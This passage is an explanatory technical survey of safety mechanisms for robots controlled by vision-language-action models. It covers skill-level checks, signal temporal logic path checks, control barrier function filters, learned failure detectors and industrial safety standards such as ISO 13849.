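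General-purpose models can now control robots this way too. Qin and colleagues cite a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks in which GPT-6 Astra issued hand movements without fine-tuning for them. It succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 19.3% for the best trained robot policy and 6.9% for π0.5, a widely used VLA.

### Keeping a layer of named skills

The oldest solution is to keep named actions and have the motor policy carry them out. SayCan did this in 2022 by estimating success for each named skill, regardless of which controller moved the arm. In the newer systems that Qin and colleagues survey, a planner calls a VLA as one of several skills. Some VLAs, including π0.5 and Gemini Robotics 1.5, also state subtasks in words before producing movements. Software can then check preconditions when a subtask starts and effects when it ends.

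Checking effects between subtasks can catch a common error. *SAFE* (2025) shows simulated runs in which a VLA missed its grasp and went on to the placing movement with an empty gripper. A check after "pick up" would have stopped the robot there if the system had divided the task at that point and recognized that the gripper was empty.

However, the name of a subtask doesn't determine how the arm will move. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tested π0.5 on simulated tabletop tasks with an unrelated object placed near the target or in the arm's way. The policy completed 63% of the runs but disturbed the unrelated object in 66%. A precondition check on "put the bowl on the cabinet" would have passed in these scenes, because the bowl was there and the cabinet was within reach.

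### Checking the predicted path

Another approach is to check where the robot is about to go. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) extends the operators of LTL to measured quantities such as distance and speed, and can attach time limits to them. *STeP* (2026), for example, uses "always", "eventually" and "until" over an interval from $a$ to $b$. An STL predicate compares a number with zero. *Logic-VLA* (2026) expresses obstacle avoidance as

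$$\lVert s_t - O\rVert - d_{\min} \ge 0,$$

where $s_t$ is the robot's position at time $t$, $O$ is the obstacle's position and $d_{\min}$ is the required clearance.

An STL formula also has a *robustness score*. *Video2STL* (2026) explains that the score is positive if the path satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and that the size of the score shows by how much. The operator "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" takes the highest.

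Suppose a robot must always stay at least 0.48 meters from people, and its planned route passes someone at these distances:

| Point on the route | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance (m) | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Margin (m) | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

The score is the smallest margin, 0.07, so the route passes. If the clearance at point 3 were 0.40 meters, the score would be −0.08 and the check would reject the route. Unlike a yes-or-no answer, the score also lets software choose the safest of several acceptable routes.

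Scores become harder to interpret when a formula mixes units. If the same robot must also stay below 2.60 meters per second and plans to reach 2.58, the combined score is 0.02, because under the basic definition 0.02 meters per second is a smaller margin than 0.07 meters, although the two aren't comparable. Designers can rescale the quantities, but they then have to decide what speed margin is equivalent to a given distance margin.

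### EvoPlan's learned rule

EvoPlan (July 2026), the system by Nukapotula and colleagues that checks both named actions and routes, learns its STL rule from recordings of people steering robots along sidewalks. The recordings contain only acceptable driving, so the software creates bad examples by altering them, for instance by making the robot speed or crowd someone. It then searches for a formula that separates the two sets. The result has 17 conditions, including the 0.48-meter clearance and

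$$\Box(\text{crowd} \ge 3 \;\vee\; \text{clearance} \ge 0.6).$$

If one person is nearby and the robot passes at 0.55 meters, the score is $\max(1-3,\; 0.55-0.6) = -0.05$, a violation. If four people are nearby, the score is $\max(4-3,\; -0.05) = 1$. In the recordings, drivers apparently passed closer to people in crowds.

If a route violates this rule, the planner has to make a new plan before the robot moves. The STL rule tests only the motion and doesn't check whether the skill had its assumed effect, so a robot can keep its distance from everyone and still fail to grasp an object.

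People can also move after the check. The robot came within 0.48 meters of someone in three of five simulated factory missions among 9 to 15 pedestrians, although the software also monitored the rule during the run. In one of those three missions, it hit a pedestrian because the crowd left it no acceptable new plan in time.

The learned rule is only a rough guide to danger. When Nukapotula and colleagues applied it to 1,696 simulated collisions with people, it flagged 52% of them, along with 22% of the recordings without contact. Used as a shield that predicted five steps ahead, it still reduced the share of one navigation policy's runs that ended in a collision from 38.1% to 18.5%, while the success rate fell only from 58.7% to 57.6%. The simulator supplied everyone's exact position in this test.

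On a physical robot, the distances have to come from sensors. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) estimates robustness scores from camera images and uses conformal prediction to bound the error. One calibration covers a family of formulas, so engineers can change the rule without retraining the monitor.

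A VLA's own predictions can serve as the path, but only a short one. Many VLAs output a *chunk* of future commands at once. In one simulated setup, a chunk has eight commands and lasts 0.4 seconds, so a hand moving at 0.5 meters per second would travel 20 cm. Some chunks are longer, but the robot may not finish them. *FailureSpot* (2026) notes that the VLA π0 predicts 50 commands and the robot carries out five before π0 predicts again. Checking all 50 would mostly test movements the robot never makes.

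### Filtering commands with control barrier functions

A filter can instead correct each command just before the robot carries it out. A *control barrier function* $h(x)$ is positive when the state $x$ is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If $h$ is the distance between the hand and a stationary glass, the inequality limits how fast the hand may approach. With $\alpha = 10$ per second, the limit is 1 meter per second at a distance of 10 cm, 0.2 at 2 cm, and zero at the surface. As long as the inequality holds,

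$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-10t},$$

which never reaches zero. Movements away from the glass are unrestricted.

The filter selects, from the commands that satisfy the inequality, the one closest to the VLA's command. It works without named actions or access to the VLA's internals.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a filter, called AEGIS, for VLAs. At the start of a task, a vision-language model identifies the obstacle most likely to be in the way. A detector finds it in the image, and software uses depth measurements to fit an ellipsoid around it. Another ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand, and the filter keeps the two ellipsoids apart. Each correction takes about 0.4 milliseconds.

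In 1,600 simulated runs, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free runs from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, because knocked-over objects had often blocked the task. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle could move the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training, such as unusually high ones. The arm behaved erratically in those positions.

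Hu and colleagues prove that the hand can't hit the obstacle if the system has picked the right object and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. Collisions still occurred in 31% of runs, because the vision software misidentified or underestimated obstacles and because the filter didn't protect the rest of the arm.

Agarwal's filter adds ellipsoids for the wrist and forearm and tracks the obstacle as it moves. The table shows averages over six simulated conditions, five of them with a moving obstacle.

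| System | Obstacle disturbed | Task completed | Completed without disturbing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 65.6% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| With AEGIS | 35.7% | 62.6% | 44.9% |
| With Agarwal's filter | 27.3% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

"Disturbed" is a strict measure that counts any unplanned movement of more than 1 mm. The rate of recorded contact between robot and obstacle falls from 53.9% for π0.5 alone to 13.2% with Agarwal's filter. On a small physical arm, the robot touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it.

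Better perception would prevent only some of the remaining collisions. In the condition where the obstacle moved farthest, the collision rate was 22.4% with camera tracking and 18.4% with exact information about the obstacle's shape and motion. The filter only approximates how the arm's joints will move, leaves the elbow and upper arm unprotected, and doesn't account for the obstacle's speed.

If no command satisfies all the constraints, the software carries out the VLA's original command, which removes the protection in some of the tightest situations. Stopping would usually be safer, although a moving obstacle could still hit a stationary arm.

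### Detecting failure during motion

A learned *failure detector* estimates whether the VLA is about to fail at its task. *VLA-Scope* (2026) summarizes earlier detectors, which looked for inconsistent commands or unfamiliar images. Unfamiliar images are a poor warning sign for a VLA, because people use these models for tasks outside their training.

*SAFE* instead reads the VLA's internal activations, the numbers its network computes before it outputs a command. When a task was going wrong, these activations tended to fall in the same region, even for different tasks. A small network trained on successful and failed runs converts the activations into a failure score in under a millisecond. On simulated tasks outside the detector's training, a failed run received a higher score than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing.

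The score may rise only after the robot has failed. In two of *SAFE*'s real-robot examples, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. Therefore, in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained their detector, VLA-TuG, on the part of each failed run before the mistake. They measured the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Random alarms at the start of runs would score 20%.

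| Tasks outside the detector's training | SAFE | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks with familiar skills | 40.4% | 40.2% |
| New skills | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| Physical robot | 25.1% | 25.8% |

VLA-TuG's advantage is clearest for new skills. On the physical robot, neither detector did much better than random alarms. The results also depend on how accurately Gemini 3.5 Flash labeled the start of each failure from video.

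Podolinsky and colleagues also calibrate the alarm threshold to limit both false alarms and missed failures, whereas *SAFE*'s guarantee covers only false alarms. They repeated the calibration on 14 splits of the data. In four to seven splits, depending on the target levels, no threshold could meet both targets, and the software reported this instead of choosing one. In the remaining splits, both targets were always met on familiar tasks, but the false-alarm target was met on unfamiliar tasks only 40% to 86% of the time.

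As with false blocks, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when failures are rare. If a detector catches 60% of failures and gives a false alarm in 20% of successful runs, 75% of its alarms are correct when half of all runs fail, but only about 14% are correct when 5% fail. The detector becomes less useful as the robot improves, unless its false-alarm rate also falls.

The robot also needs to stay safe while the software decides what to do. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues use a fast classifier to detect anomalies and a slower language model to choose a fallback. While the language model is choosing, the motion controller keeps every fallback possible. A drone, for example, would stay within reach of its landing sites until the model had chosen one.

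### Which hazards each check can detect

Suppose a robot carries a cup of bleach past a shelf and a person, towards a counter with a bowl of salad on it.

| Check | Information it uses | Can catch | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named-skill check | Predicates about objects | Pouring bleach into the salad, if a rule forbids it | The forearm about to hit the shelf |
| Path check | Predicted positions and speeds | A route too close to the person | The contents of the cup |
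| Barrier filter | Distances to modelled obstacles | The arm approaching the shelf, if the shelf is modelled | The contents of the cup |
| Failure detector | The VLA's internal activations | A grasp that is going wrong | Bleach poured neatly into the salad as instructed |

A failure detector is trained on whether the robot completed the task, so nothing in its training would make it raise an alarm when the robot successfully carries out a harmful instruction.

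Some systems pass information from one layer to another. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) mentions work by Brunke and colleagues that uses barrier functions to enforce rules about what objects are and how they relate. Once a rule forbids bleach above food, the filter can treat the space above the food as an obstacle. Someone still has to write the rule or have a model suggest it, and the robot has to recognise the bleach.

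### Safety functions in industry

Factories usually protect people with a separate *safety function*, such as stopping a machine when someone comes too close. ISO 13849, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, sets reliability levels for these functions. Its performance level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. In a Category 3 design, no single fault may disable the protection.

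Testing alone can hardly establish such a rate. By the rule of three used earlier for harm-free runs, a test would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years for one robot. Engineers therefore use simple components with known failure rates and calculate the overall rate. This requires *deterministic* behaviour, in which the same input always produces the same response within a known time. The response time also determines how far away a person must be for the robot to stop before contact.

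The function should also be independent of the software that moves the robot, so that a single fault can't both cause a dangerous movement and prevent the stop. A VLA that monitored itself would fail this requirement. Its activations may contain useful warnings, but an error that misdirects the arm may also distort them.

Conventional sensors meet these requirements but can't distinguish a trained operator from an intruder. The edge-robotics design by Huang and colleagues tries to combine learned perception with a deterministic response. A neural network detects people in camera images, and fixed code slows the robot when a person is in an outer zone and stops it when they are in an inner one, within a calculated distance of the robot. If the calculation takes too long or the supply voltage becomes unstable, the code triggers an emergency stop.

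The average delay from image to decision was 35 to 40 milliseconds. The longest was 58 milliseconds over 10,000 cycles, or roughly six minutes of operation, so it isn't a proven upper limit. When Huang and colleagues deliberately caused faults, the system detected a stalled processor in 2 milliseconds and a voltage drop in 38. Detecting a sensor fault took 2 seconds, because the software waits that long to rule out brief interference. A computer needs about 40 seconds to restart after a serious fault, and during that time the second computer continues to protect people without a backup.

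These tests cover timing and hardware faults but don't measure how often the detector misses a person. Fixed code makes the response to a detection predictable, but it can't respond to someone the detector misses. Huang and colleagues present the design as a practical route towards Category 3 and performance level d, and don't claim full certification. Their attempts to recognise unusual objects and behaviour are further from use, since these ran on a separate workstation and scored 0.45 on one of the six datasets, slightly worse than guessing.

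A more cautious arrangement would keep a conventional distance sensor and let the learned detector trigger extra stops but never cancel any. If the detector missed someone, the sensor would still protect them as well as it would on its own. However, the robot would still stop for trained operators who could safely work beside it.
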